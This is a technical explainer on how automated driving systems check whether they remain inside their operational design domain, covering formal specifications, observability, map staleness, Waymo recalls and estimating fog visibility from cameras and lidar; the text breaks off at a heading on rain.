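# How an automated driving system can tell whether it is still inside its operational design domain

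## What an operational design domain is and why the vehicle must check it

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which engineers have designed an automated driving system. It may restrict the system to certain places, hours, weather, road surfaces or traffic. For example, it might include only motorways or a single city, and exclude rain heavier than a stated rate. The developer's evidence that the vehicle drives safely applies only within the ODD, so a vehicle that leaves it should restrict its driving, hand over to a person or stop. To do this reliably, the vehicle must be able to tell, while driving, whether it is still inside its ODD.

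Much of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A feature may keep the distance to the car ahead, as adaptive cruise control does, or steer and brake together on a motorway, but the driver does the rest of the driving and supervises the feature. From Level 3 upward, the machine performs the whole driving task: steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning maneuvers and signaling. Choosing the destination is not part of the task. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can do all of this on a sustained basis, so the term applies only to Levels 3 to 5.

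Driver assistance features also have ODDs, but a human driver is already watching the road when the conditions end. At Level 3, the ADS prompts a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person responds. At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready to take over, so the ADS must handle the end of its ODD without human help. A Level 5 system would have an unlimited ODD.

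A Level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The maneuver that brings it there is the minimal risk maneuver. SAE International leaves the form of this maneuver open, so the vehicle may stop in its lane, leave the active lanes before stopping, or drive back to a depot. SAE also accepts that an ADS may briefly operate outside its ODD during the maneuver. If a car's ODD excludes fog and the car detects fog only once surrounded by it, the car has to carry out the maneuver in fog.

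A vehicle can leave its ODD without conditions getting worse. One of SAE International's examples is a Level 3 feature for dense freeway traffic, whose domain ends when the traffic clears.

### How engineers write a domain down

Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, arranged operating conditions as a tree, with broad classes at the top and specific conditions further down. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published this work as a specification, PAS 1883. It informed an international standard, ISO 34503, which appeared as ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), and BSI (2025) has since recast the British document as a guide to applying the international one. Both trees have the same top level:

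| Class | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Things with a fixed location | Zones, road types, lanes, signs, road surface, junctions, tunnels, roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, atmosphere and connectivity | Wind, rain, snow, fog, smoke, light, radio and satellite signals |
| Dynamic elements | Things that move | Traffic density and flow, types of road user, the vehicle's own speed |

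Each condition in the tree is an ODD attribute. Khastgir lists icy and wet roads under scenery because they describe the road surface, although the weather usually causes these conditions and can change them within minutes.

An attribute becomes useful once it has a measurable limit. Khastgir specifies rainfall in millimeters per hour, averaged over a stated time and area, and suggests bands from light rain (under 2.5 mm/h) to cloudburst (over 100 mm/h). Under ISO's rules, a developer who chooses a broad attribute accepts everything beneath it in the tree, so an ODD that permits "rainfall" without qualification permits cloudbursts. If a system can handle only light rain, its ODD must state that limit.

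Real definitions do not always meet this standard. Khastgir reproduces the ODD of the Capri project, which ran an off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The ODD allowed wind up to 15 m/s and rain up to 10 mm/h, limits that a vehicle or an operator could check by measurement. But for standing water, the checklist version allowed "small depths only" without giving a depth, and the version written in sentences set no limit. A vehicle in front of a deep puddle would therefore be outside the ODD under the checklist but inside it under the other version.

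Limits can also depend on one another. In an example from ISO, an ADS may drive at up to 70 km/h when it is dry but only 40 km/h in rain. This is hard to express in a checklist that treats each attribute separately. Limits can involve time as well. If an ODD tolerates heavy rain for up to two minutes, the vehicle needs a record of recent conditions as well as a current reading.

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects to the name "ODD taxonomy" for these trees. They classify the world in which vehicles drive, while an ODD belongs to one particular system and changes whenever engineers change that system's sensors or design. The objection is partly about wording, but it also matters in practice because the same stretch of foggy road can be inside one car's ODD and outside another's.

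### The check as a formula

Consider a driverless Level 4 car traveling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its ODD requires at least 150 m of visibility and enough grip to brake at 4 m/s². Visibility here means meteorological visibility, the distance at which contrast, or the light of a collimated beam, has fallen to 5 percent. Suppose also that the car may use only roads on its map and may not exceed 20 m/s. Shakeri builds specifications from short statements, each of which compares one attribute with a value, and joins them with logical connectives. In that style the car's ODD specification is:

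Spec = (R = mapped) ∧ (V ≥ 150 m) ∧ (b ≥ 4 m/s²) ∧ (v ≤ 20 m/s)

R is the status of the road, V the visibility, b the hardest braking that the tires and the surface allow, and v the car's speed. The sign ∧ means "and", so one false statement makes the whole specification false. With "not" (¬) added, the notation can express simple dependencies between attributes. For example, the rule about speed in rain becomes (v ≤ 70 km/h) ∧ ¬(rain ∧ v > 40 km/h).

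The formal account of monitoring follows in a few steps. Every attribute has a set of possible values. All combinations of these values together make up the operational domain, which Shakeri writes as a product, D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ. The ODD is the part of this space in which the specification is true. The current operational domain, here c for short, is the single combination of values that applies at the vehicle's present time and place. Then

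c ∈ ODD ⟺ Spec(c) = true.

On a clear, dry day the car might have c = (mapped, 2,000 m, 7 m/s², 20 m/s). All four statements are true, so the car is inside its domain. If fog cuts visibility to 120 m, the second statement becomes false and the car is outside its domain, even though nothing else has changed. Shakeri defines ODD monitoring as establishing whether the current operational domain, as the vehicle's sensors measure it, satisfies the ODD specification.

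The check is trivial to compute because it consists of four comparisons. The difficulty is that ODD membership depends on the actual conditions c, while the ODD monitor, the onboard function that does the checking, has only the measured values ĉ. If the true visibility is 140 m and the car's estimate is 155 m, then Spec(ĉ) is true but Spec(c) is false, and the car keeps driving outside its domain. An ODD exit occurs when the actual conditions stop meeting the specification, whether or not the monitor detects it.

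The account therefore depends on a vehicle being able to measure every attribute in its specification accurately enough that errors do not carry a value across a limit. Shakeri acknowledges that a vehicle may have no detector for some attributes, such as smoke, and that methods of measuring the rest remain largely unstandardized. ISO expects an ADS to compare current conditions with its ODD in near real time, but its standard, like Khastgir's earlier one, explicitly leaves monitoring requirements for the attributes out of scope. A developer can therefore write a well-formed ODD under either standard without showing that the vehicle can evaluate it.

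Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) take a compatible view of safety monitoring more broadly in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They write that classical monitors work well where engineers can measure the state of the system and its environment and can state the hazards as rules. They add that engineers often use learned components because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions.

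Another weakness of the formula is that it covers only the attributes somebody thought to include. The specification above sets no limit on wind. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, an attribute that a specification omits may take any value, so a car in a violent crosswind is still formally inside its ODD. Stricter conventions are possible, but ISO concedes that in practice no ODD definition will cover everything that can occur where a vehicle operates, which is partly why it asks for fallback maneuvers.

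### Who can keep the vehicle inside

Designers can enforce some of the domain's conditions without sensing the weather. For the condition on roads, they can restrict the car's routes to mapped roads within a geofence, a virtual border around the service area. R = mapped then stays true as long as the map is current and the car knows its position. The speed limit is even easier to enforce because the ADS controls the speed.

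The operator can also decide whether the car sets out. SAE International describes a dispatching entity that verifies that each vehicle is ready for service and then engages its ADS. At that point an operator can check the forecast and keep the fleet in the depot on a morning of widespread fog or ice, which prevents many unsuitable trips with little effort.

Neither measure can account for a fog bank that forms in a dip in the road twenty minutes after departure. A map records what was true when it was surveyed, and a dispatch decision relies on what the operator knew at the time. Weather reports can also miss local conditions. Khastgir notes that rainfall can vary over seconds and over distances as short as tens of meters, and that the rate at the vehicle's exact position may be much higher than the reported average. The example car covers 1.2 km every minute, so it would cross a 300 m fog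 bank in 15 seconds. A wet patch from a burst water main would not appear in any weather report.

A dispatcher can keep monitoring conditions after departure, and a safety operator may do so during trials. But a remote person can detect a fog bank only through sensors, and unless there are sensors along that stretch of road, they have to rely on those on the car. The vehicle therefore has to check visibility and grip itself while it drives.

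The vehicle must also check early. Braking to a stop from 20 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 5 seconds and 50 m, plus any delay in detection. ISO therefore calls for monitoring that forecasts an approaching boundary early enough for the ADS to respond. The ADS can then start a minimal risk maneuver, ask a person to take over if one is available, or continue in a degraded mode.

### Why safety arguments depend on the check

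Suppose the developer wants to show that the example car can stop for a stationary obstacle on the road ahead. Assume one second between detecting the obstacle and braking, and assume, generously, that the car detects the obstacle as far away as the meteorological visibility. The stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2b) = 20 × 1 + 400/8 = 70 m,

which is comfortably less than 150 m. The argument is sound, and it uses both conditions in the ODD as premises. On ice that allows braking at only 1 m/s², the same formula gives 220 m, and the car hits an obstacle that it detected at 150 m. In fog with 40 m of visibility the car hits the obstacle even on a dry road that allows braking at 7 m/s², because it still needs about 49 m to stop.

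With 100 m of visibility and good grip, on the other hand, the car is outside its ODD but would still stop in time. Leaving the ODD removes the guarantee but doesn't necessarily cause a crash. Dario and colleagues likewise write that performance may fall outside the ODD without necessarily creating a safety problem. The developer chose 150 m to leave a margin, perhaps for worse sensors or slower reactions than those assumed in the calculation, but nobody has shown how much of that margin is left once visibility drops below 150 m.

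Test results are conditional in the same way. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes how engineers use the ODD to derive design requirements, generate test scenarios and analyze risks, so the choice of ODD affects what they test from the start. Even within the ODD, tests cover only a sample of situations. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every driving situation, and that the realistic aim is to cover the design's essential scenarios. In *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, Weyns and Andersson (2023) say that testing supports claims only about the parts of the ODD that someone has tested. They add that a neural network will still produce outputs for inputs unlike its training data, with no guarantee that these are accurate. A hundred thousand kilometers in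 clear weather are therefore good evidence about driving in clear weather but little evidence about driving in fog, even though the car's software will keep steering there.

A safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough to deploy, must therefore show both that the risk is acceptable whenever Spec(c) is true and that the vehicle will detect when Spec(c) becomes false and respond in time. Without the second part, the argument would not cover a car that meets weather outside its ODD. Sun's *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* likewise concludes that an ADS must monitor its operating conditions and their risks in real time, because the ODD limits the safety of the ADS to a particular context. Regulators now also set common safety requirements for these systems, and a UN forum adopted the first global rules in June 2026, according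 to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

Fog, spray and darkness impair many of the sensors and learned components that the vehicle needs to detect them. Its evidence about whether it is still inside its operational design domain may therefore be poorest just as it leaves.

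## Which conditions a vehicle can observe, and how early

An ODD can include any condition, but a vehicle can check only those that affect its sensor data. In control theory, a system is observable if a record of its outputs is enough to determine its internal state. ODD monitoring requires less. The example car must determine whether visibility is at least 150 m, but it does not need to distinguish 900 m from 2,000 m. For this purpose, a condition is observable if no situation inside the ODD produces the same sensor history as one outside it.

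A situation s is the state of the road, weather, traffic and car up to the present moment. The sensor history h(s) is everything the car's sensors have recorded in that time. In symbols, the condition is observable if, for every pair of situations,

h(s₁) = h(s₂) ⟹ Spec(s₁) = Spec(s₂).

Suppose a car is holding a steady 20 m/s on a straight road, on a night just below freezing. The asphalt is bare in s₁ and covered by a film of clear ice in s₂. Holding a constant speed takes so little force that the tires barely slip on either surface. If the cameras also record the same dark road, the sensor histories h(s₁) and h(s₂) are the same. An ODD monitor M is a function of the sensor history, so it gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one of them. A larger neural network or more training data would not help, because the input is the same.

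When an icy road and a road with good grip produce the same sensor readings, the monitor can still guess based on how often ice occurs. If ice is present on one in fifty nights with those readings, a monitor that always reports good grip is right 98 percent of the time but misses the ice every time. To distinguish the two roads, the developer has to add a sensor that responds differently to ice, make the car brake and measure the result, or get information from outside the vehicle.

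Real sensors are noisy, so two situations more often produce overlapping ranges of histories than identical ones. The overlap limits how reliably a monitor can tell the situations apart. For any monitor, the rate of misses in one situation and the rate of false alarms in the other add up to at least 1 − D, where D measures how far the two distributions of histories differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For example, if a monitor relies on a single visibility estimate with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 15 m, D is about 0.26 for true visibilities of 145 m and 155 m. The two error rates then add up to at least 74 percent, compared with 100 percent for a coin toss.

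Averaging 25 independent readings would cut that sum to about 10 percent, but it would not reduce any error that all the readings share. At one independent reading per second, the car would also travel 500 m while collecting them.

### How far ahead the car must know

Shakeri defines monitoring in terms of the conditions at the vehicle's present time and place, but the formal scheme also has a variable, the local operational domain, for conditions at other times and places. The example car needs this second variable to stay out of icy or flooded stretches, because it has to evaluate its ODD specification for road it has not yet reached.

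The car's stopping distance, d = v·t + v²/(2b) = 70 m, is therefore also the minimum warning distance it needs to stop before the boundary. This assumes that the road leading up to the boundary allows braking at 4 m/s². If the peak friction coefficient (the largest tire force the road can support divided by the load on the tire) is 0.3, the hardest possible braking is 0.3 × 9.81 ≈ 2.9 m/s², and the car needs about 88 m. A car that recognized the boundary only 70 m ahead would cross it at about 10 m/s.

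Slow recognition uses up distance too. If the monitor waits for three seconds of consistent readings before it acts, the car needs 130 m, which is most of the 150 m of visibility its ODD guarantees.

Some boundaries are less dangerous to cross. When fog thickens gradually, for example, the car can slow down and stop inside it. The 70 m matters most for ice, deep water and closed lanes, which are dangerous to enter at all.

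The formula also works in reverse. If the car can recognize a condition only from a distance L, the highest speed from which it can still stop in time is

v = −bt + √(b²t² + 2bL).

For L = 20 m this gives 9.3 m/s, or about 33 km/h. Driving more slowly can therefore give the car enough time to respond to a condition it would otherwise recognize too late.

### Sorting conditions by how the car can observe them

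The table sorts common ODD attributes by what the car must do to observe them. The delays are rough figures for ordinary equipment. Lidar, which appears in two rows, measures distance with laser pulses.

| Class | Condition | Measurement | Typical delay | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly measured | Time | Satellite or network clock | Milliseconds | Negligible |
| | Position | Satellite signals, wheel and inertial sensors | About 0.1 s | Reflections from buildings shift the result by meters |
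| | Air temperature | Thermometer on the front of the car | A minute or more | The road surface can be several degrees colder than the air |
| Inferred from outside sensors | Precipitation | Windshield rain sensor, camera, lidar | Seconds | Spray from a truck resembles rain |
| | Fog | Loss of contrast in camera images, lidar echoes | Seconds | A dirty lens also reduces contrast |
| | Lane markings | Camera | About 0.1 s | Worn paint vanishes, and tar seams resemble lines |
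| Observable only by acting on the road | Grip | Wheel slip during braking or acceleration | Until the next firm braking | Gentle braking shows only a minimum |
| Observable only on arrival | Black ice | Sudden wheel slip | No warning before contact | Looks like damp or bare asphalt |
| | Water depth | Drag on the wheels, water level on the body | No warning before contact | The surface hides the bottom |
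| Not observable on board | Conditions beyond the next bend | Reports from elsewhere | Minutes to hours | Old or too coarse |

At 20 m/s, a thermometer that lags by a minute shows the air temperature 1.2 km behind the car. This lag hardly matters on a plain, but it does on a road that descends into a cold valley. Measuring grip has a similar limitation, because even firm braking tests only the road under the tires.

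A condition's class depends on the vehicle's equipment. A camera that could reliably distinguish ice from water at 100 m would move black ice into the second class, and a message from a car ahead can reveal what lies beyond the bend.

Water on a road is an example of a partly observable condition. On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reached a flooded section of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road. Waymo told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that the car detected water that was potentially too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

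The car had evidence of danger, so this was partly a failure to act on it. But a car can detect water without being able to measure its depth. Under the assumptions of the running example, a car traveling at 40 mph needs about 58 m to stop. From that distance, a sensor 2 m above the road views the water at an angle of only 2 degrees, and the surface mostly reflects what is above it. Stopping for every sheet of water would block roads over harmless puddles, but crossing every one would eventually take the car into deep water.

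### Why a crowded road can look empty

Traffic density is the number of vehicles per kilometer per lane:

k = N / (L·n),

where N is the number of vehicles, L the length of road in kilometers and n the number of lanes. The car detects individual vehicles anyway, so density looks like an easy attribute to measure. The trouble is that vehicles hide one another.

Suppose an ODD allows at most 25 vehicles per kilometer per lane, and the car counts the vehicles in the next 200 m of one lane. Assume that it always detects the nearest vehicle, that each vehicle leaves the next one visible with probability p, and that it detects nothing beyond the first hidden vehicle. If the lane holds m vehicles, the expected count is

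1 + p + p² + … + p^(m−1) = (1 − p^m) / (1 − p).

On a quiet road with 10 vehicles per kilometer, the 200 m stretch holds two vehicles. The gaps are wide, so let p be 0.8. The expected count is then 1.8, which gives an estimated density of 9 vehicles per kilometer. On a crowded road with 40 vehicles per kilometer, the same stretch holds eight. With short gaps and p = 0.2, the expected count is 1.25, and the estimate is about 6 vehicles per kilometer. The estimated density is therefore lower on the crowded road, even though that road is well outside the ODD.

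An ADS can estimate traffic density better by dividing its vehicle count by the length of lane in view. Repeating the count does not help, because vehicles hide one another each time. At 40 vehicles per kilometer, vehicles are on average 25 m apart from front to front, so the spacing of even two consecutive vehicles gives some evidence of density. Neighboring lanes are more useful than the car's own lane, where the ADS chooses the gap itself. Speed also helps, since dense motorway traffic is usually slow. The ADS can therefore often observe density from its whole sensor history even when a simple count is misleading.

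Whether underestimating traffic density is dangerous depends on the ODD. If a Level 3 feature works only in dense traffic, the error makes it hand back control sooner than necessary. If the ODD sets a maximum density, the same error lets the car keep driving outside its domain.

### When the map is out of date

Reading an attribute from a map takes almost no time, but the information may be old. Suppose an operator refreshes its map every 24 hours and a road crew closes a lane for eight hours. If the closure starts at a random time, the probability that it begins and ends between two refreshes, and so never appears on the map, is (24 − 8)/24, or two thirds.

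The example car's specification would not catch them either. A closed lane is still a mapped lane, so the condition R = mapped remains true. The developer would have to add a condition that the lane is open, and the car would have to check it against signs, cones or a recent message.

Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems in June 2026 after its cars drove into freeway construction zones. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into these zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put mitigations in place. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on June 8 it decided to issue the recall.

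The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so up-to-date map data could in principle have kept the cars away. However, Waymo attributes the entries to a failure to recognize the construction zones, to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or to both, so the recall does not prove that a stale map caused them. It does show that when map data fail to keep a car out of a closed lane, the ADS has to recognize the signs and cones and respond correctly, even though they are often observable from well over 70 m.

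Waymo's remedy included new software that improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority and reduced speed when the car detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned zones better, and enabled more remote assistance for cars that entered one anyway. All the affected vehicles had the new software by June 29.

It did not end the problem. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight similar incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more cars entering coned-off lanes after a further software update. California barred Waymo from its freeways from November 11 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo issued another recall later that month and was still working on a remedy, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed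 Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026), which also notes that Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway closures. The safety researcher Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, had already questioned in June how well the company validated its fixes, and the autumn incidents strengthen that criticism.

Sun proposes comparing the lane markings and landmarks a vehicle detects with a detailed map, and treating the results as evidence about whether the vehicle has left its ODD. This could reveal a repainted or rerouted road. It would be less useful for detecting a temporary closure, because a crew may set out cones without changing the painted lines, and the lane would still match the map.

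Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, local emergency officials can also notify manufacturers of a temporary zone that their vehicles must not enter, and must leave if already inside. This helps during a fire or a police operation, but only once officials know about the problem and have defined the zone.

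### Whether to write only observable conditions into the ODD

A developer could avoid much of this difficulty by writing the ODD only in terms of conditions the car can observe. The monitor would then evaluate exactly what the definition states. Precise limits also make testing easier. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which applies the concept to farm machinery, argues that defined boundaries, unlike fuzzy ones, allow precise measurement and a reliable assessment of test coverage. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) formalizes such limits by giving every attribute a unit and a constraint. However, a condition can have a unit and still be unobservable. Braking capability is expressed in m/s², but the example car cannot measure it 70 m ahead.

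If the developer leaves such conditions out, the ODD can include situations the car cannot handle safely. Suppose the developer replaces the requirement for 4 m/s² of braking with "air temperature at least 5 °C and no rain". The car can check both, but a warm, dry road with a diesel spill now counts as inside the ODD. The argument that the car can stop within 70 m also relied on the braking requirement, so the developer must now show that warm, dry roads nearly always provide enough grip and estimate how often they do not.

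The alternative is to keep the physical condition in the ODD and have the monitor check an observable proxy with a stricter limit. For example, with the 15 m standard deviation used above, the monitor could require an estimate of 185 m before accepting that visibility is at least 150 m. A road just below the true limit would then pass a single check only about 1 percent of the time. But a road with 170 m of visibility, well inside the ODD, would fail 84 percent of the time, and one with 200 m would fail 16 percent of the time.

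Proxies for grip can rule out more safe driving time. For example, a city might have 60 mornings a year below 3 °C, of which 10 bring ice. An operator that keeps its cars in the depot on all 60 loses 50 usable mornings to avoid the 10 icy ones. A lower temperature limit would recover some of the 50, but it might also let cars out on ice, because the road can be colder than the air.

Waymo has used proxies of this kind for flooding. After the incident in April, according to NHTSA's recall report, the company used weather-related controls and map changes as an interim remedy to avoid conditions with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. These measures limited where and when the cars drove, without requiring them to judge water depth.

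In November, Waymo suspended service in San Francisco after its robotaxis caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, it acted on a forecast and paused service across the Bay Area ahead of storms and exceptionally high tides (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). The forecast gave hours of warning, whereas an onboard sensor might give seconds, but Waymo gave up trips on streets that might have stayed dry. That was probably reasonable on days when the city was asking people to avoid nonessential travel, but pausing on every rainy day would not be.

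The freeway restrictions work the same way. A car can tell from its position whether it is on a freeway much more easily than it can tell whether a lane is closed. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo withdrew in November from freeways in every market where it had used them. As long as the restriction holds, it removes the risk from closed freeway lanes, but it also rules out every ordinary freeway trip.

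A developer who finds these proxies too coarse might train a neural network to recognize ice or flooding from camera images. The network can be more precise, but it is reliable only under certain conditions. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes neural detectors from its method because assuring one would require another ODD. For instance, an ice detector that is reliable only in daylight would need a separate check for darkness. That check is manageable because darkness is fairly easy to measure, but the developer still has to include it.

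The stronger option is to keep the physical conditions in the ODD and state an observable proxy beside each one, because the safety argument depends on the physical conditions but the monitor has to use something it can evaluate in time. For each proxy, the developer should show how often it accepts an unsafe road, how often it rejects a safe one and how many meters of warning it gives. If the warning distance is short, the car can drive more slowly. If no proxy predicts a patch of black ice, the car gets no warning and cannot stop before reaching it at any useful speed, so the developer has to estimate the remaining risk and justify accepting it.

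## Measuring fog, rain and light from the vehicle

An airport can measure visibility with a transmissometer, which shines a beam along a fixed path and records how much of the light arrives. Cars don't normally carry one, so the example car has to infer from its camera images and lidar echoes whether visibility is at least 150 m.

### Koschmieder's law

Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light out of the line of sight, so less of it reaches the camera. They also scatter daylight into the line of sight, which puts a gray veil over the object. Koschmieder's law combines the two effects:

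L = L₀·e^(−βd) + A·(1 − e^(−βd)).

L is the brightness the camera receives from an object at distance d, L₀ is the object's brightness without fog, and A is the brightness of the fog at the horizon. The extinction coefficient β is the share of light lost per meter, over short distances. Subtracting A from both sides shows that the object's contrast with the horizon shrinks in proportion to e^(−βd). At the meteorological visibility V, 5 percent of the contrast is left, so e^(−βV) = 0.05 and

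V = ln(20)/β ≈ 3/β.

At the example car's visibility limit of 150 m, β is 0.02 per meter, and a dark object 100 m away keeps e^(−2), or about 14 percent, of its contrast. Lidar light crosses the fog twice, so an echo from distance R keeps only e^(−2βR) of its clear-air strength. At 100 m, the echo keeps e^(−4), or about 1.8 percent. If visibility halves to 75 m, β doubles to 0.04 and the echo keeps e^(−8), or about 0.03 percent.

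The stopping calculation for the example car assumed that the car could detect an obstacle as far away as the meteorological visibility. At that distance a lidar echo keeps only 0.25 percent of its strength, so the assumption was very optimistic for lidar.

### Camera contrast against distance

Hautière, Tarel and colleagues developed the original method for a single camera on a moving car in *Automatic fog detection and estimation of visibility distance through use of an onboard camera* (2006). It works in daytime fog and relies on a flat road of uniform color, where each row of the image shows the road at a known distance. The road's brightness approaches the fog's from the bottom of the image upward, and it changes fastest at one row, the inflection point. Differentiating Koschmieder's law twice with respect to image height shows that the road at this row is 2/β away, or two thirds of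 the visibility distance V. If the road there is 100 m away, visibility is 150 m.

The method is sensitive to the car's pitch. For a camera 1.5 m above the road with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the image row showing the road 100 m ahead is only 30 pixels below the horizon. An uncorrected tilt of 0.1 degrees shifts that row by about 3.5 pixels, which changes a visibility estimate of 150 m to 134 m or 170 m, depending on the direction of the tilt. The method also fails when a truck hides the road. At night there is no daylight to form the veil, and *Nighttime Visibility Analysis and Estimation Method in the Presence of Dense Fog* notes that fog looks different enough to need separate methods.

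Another approach is to watch the same object from two distances. If its contrast is C₁ at d₁ and C₂ at d₂, then

β = ln(C₁/C₂) / (d₂ − d₁).

Suppose a dark signpost has a contrast of 0.30 at 60 m and 0.55 at 30 m. This gives β ≈ 0.020 and a visibility of 148 m. An error of ±0.02 in the contrast measured at 60 m would change the visibility to 133 m or 166 m, so one object is not enough to determine which side of the limit the car is on.

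*Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (Ding, Mota and colleagues, 2025) describes software that uses a stereo camera to build a small map of landmarks around the car. The software then finds the values of β, A and each landmark's L₀ that best fit the recorded brightnesses. It needs at least fifteen landmarks, each detected in four or more frames, and updates the result once the car has moved at least 5 m.

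On three sets of synthetic images with visibilities of 30 to 80 m, the typical error in β was between 9 and 21 percent, compared with 17 to 28 percent for an improved version of an earlier method. At 150 m, errors of 9 to 21 percent would be roughly 14 to 31 m, so the 15 m standard deviation used for the example car is near the optimistic end. Ding and colleagues also recorded about 34,000 frames of real fog near Edinburgh, but they had no reference values for its density, so they could check only that the estimates agreed with how thick the fog looked.

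The method did worst in countryside with few distinct features and among vehicles moving at similar speeds, where the distances barely change and there is no curve to fit. An object as bright as the fog (L₀ = A) doesn't help either, because its brightness is the same at every distance. Cameras also compress brightness before they save an image, and ignoring this biases the estimate of β.

All these methods need something in view to measure. On an empty road across a snowy plain, the camera may find no contrast at 150 m even on a clear day. A detailed map can help by listing signs and posts at known positions. If the camera detects a post 160 m away with more than 5 percent of its clear-air contrast, visibility along that line is good enough. If it cannot detect the post, the cause may be fog, a parked truck or dirt on the lens.

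### Lidar echoes

In fog, lidar stops receiving echoes from distant objects and picks up echoes from droplets near the sensor. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, reproduces both effects. If the simulated echo from the fog is stronger than the weakened echo from an object, a false point close to the car replaces the real one.

The loss of distant echoes is easy to compute from an ordinary point cloud as a drop in the share of points beyond some distance. In *MUSES* (2024), a dataset of real driving, 12.66 percent of lidar points lay beyond 40 m in clear weather but only 3.28 percent in fog. The average scan also had about a third fewer points in fog. In rain, the share beyond 40 m was 14.25 percent, slightly more than in clear weather. Rain does not improve lidar, so the difference probably comes from where the cars drove. A narrow street has few distant points in any weather,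 and a monitor that relied on this share could mistake it for fog.

Fog chambers remove that problem by keeping the scene fixed. Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, tested four automotive lidars in a chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France, where a transmissometer monitored the fog. A person moved calibrated targets along the sensors' line of sight to find the greatest distance at which each lidar could detect them. When visibility was below 40 m, none of the lidars detected a target 25 m or more away, even one that reflected 90 percent of the light. The targets were wet, which may have made them easier to detect, so Bijelic and colleagues treat these distances as upper limits.

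*Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) used the chamber to compare ordinary cameras with gated ones, which time their shutters to a laser flash so that they record light only from a chosen range of distances. Visibility in those tests ranged from 10 to 60 m. In *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), it rose from 10 m to over 300 m as the fog in the chamber dispersed. An echo from an object 30 m away keeps 30 percent of its strength at a visibility of 150 m and 41 percent at 200 m. But the chamber is only 30 m long, according to the 2019 paper, which is too short to show how the sensors cope with more distant objects in fog near the example car's limit.

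Lee (2026), in *Reading the Fog*, estimates β from the echoes of the droplets themselves. A neural network first separates fog points from real objects. The method then plots the logarithm of echo strength against distance for the fog points between 0.5 and 3 m from the sensor. Because the light crosses the fog twice, the slope of the line is −2β.

Lee tested this by driving toward a stationary car on a closed track in dense fog. An object detector first found the car at distances between 27 and 47 m. Over 488 lidar frames, the method predicted that distance with an average error of 1.99 m. This result came from a regression on four features, including the number of fog points and how well the line fitted them. Estimates based on β alone barely beat a baseline that used no features.

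Two obstacles limit the method's use when visibility is 150 m. The first is that the main recordings were made in much denser fog, with β at about 0.21 and visibility of only 14 m. In that fog, echo strength falls by 65 percent between 0.5 and 3 m. Over the same distance, it falls by 10 percent when visibility is 150 m and 14 percent when it is 100 m, a small difference to detect in noisy data. Lee states that the tests do not cover thin fog.

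The other is an error in the conversion to meters. Lee divides 3.912 by β and describes this as the constant for a 5 percent threshold, but 3.912 is ln(50), the constant for a 2 percent threshold. For β = 0.02, the formula gives 196 m instead of 150 m. A car that used this formula to check its 150 m limit would keep driving until the true meteorological visibility fell below about 115 m.

Results also depend on the make of lidar. Linnhoff, Hofrichter and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors*, ran three models side by side on an airfield in Darmstadt, Germany, for six months. A Blickfeld sensor began to register fog when visibility dropped below 2,500 m and an Ouster below 800 m, while a Velodyne registered almost none at any visibility. All three use similar wavelengths, so Linnhoff and colleagues attribute the differences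 to the manufacturers' signal processing. A fog threshold tuned on one model could therefore be useless on another, and a software update might also change how a sensor responds to fog.

### Rain

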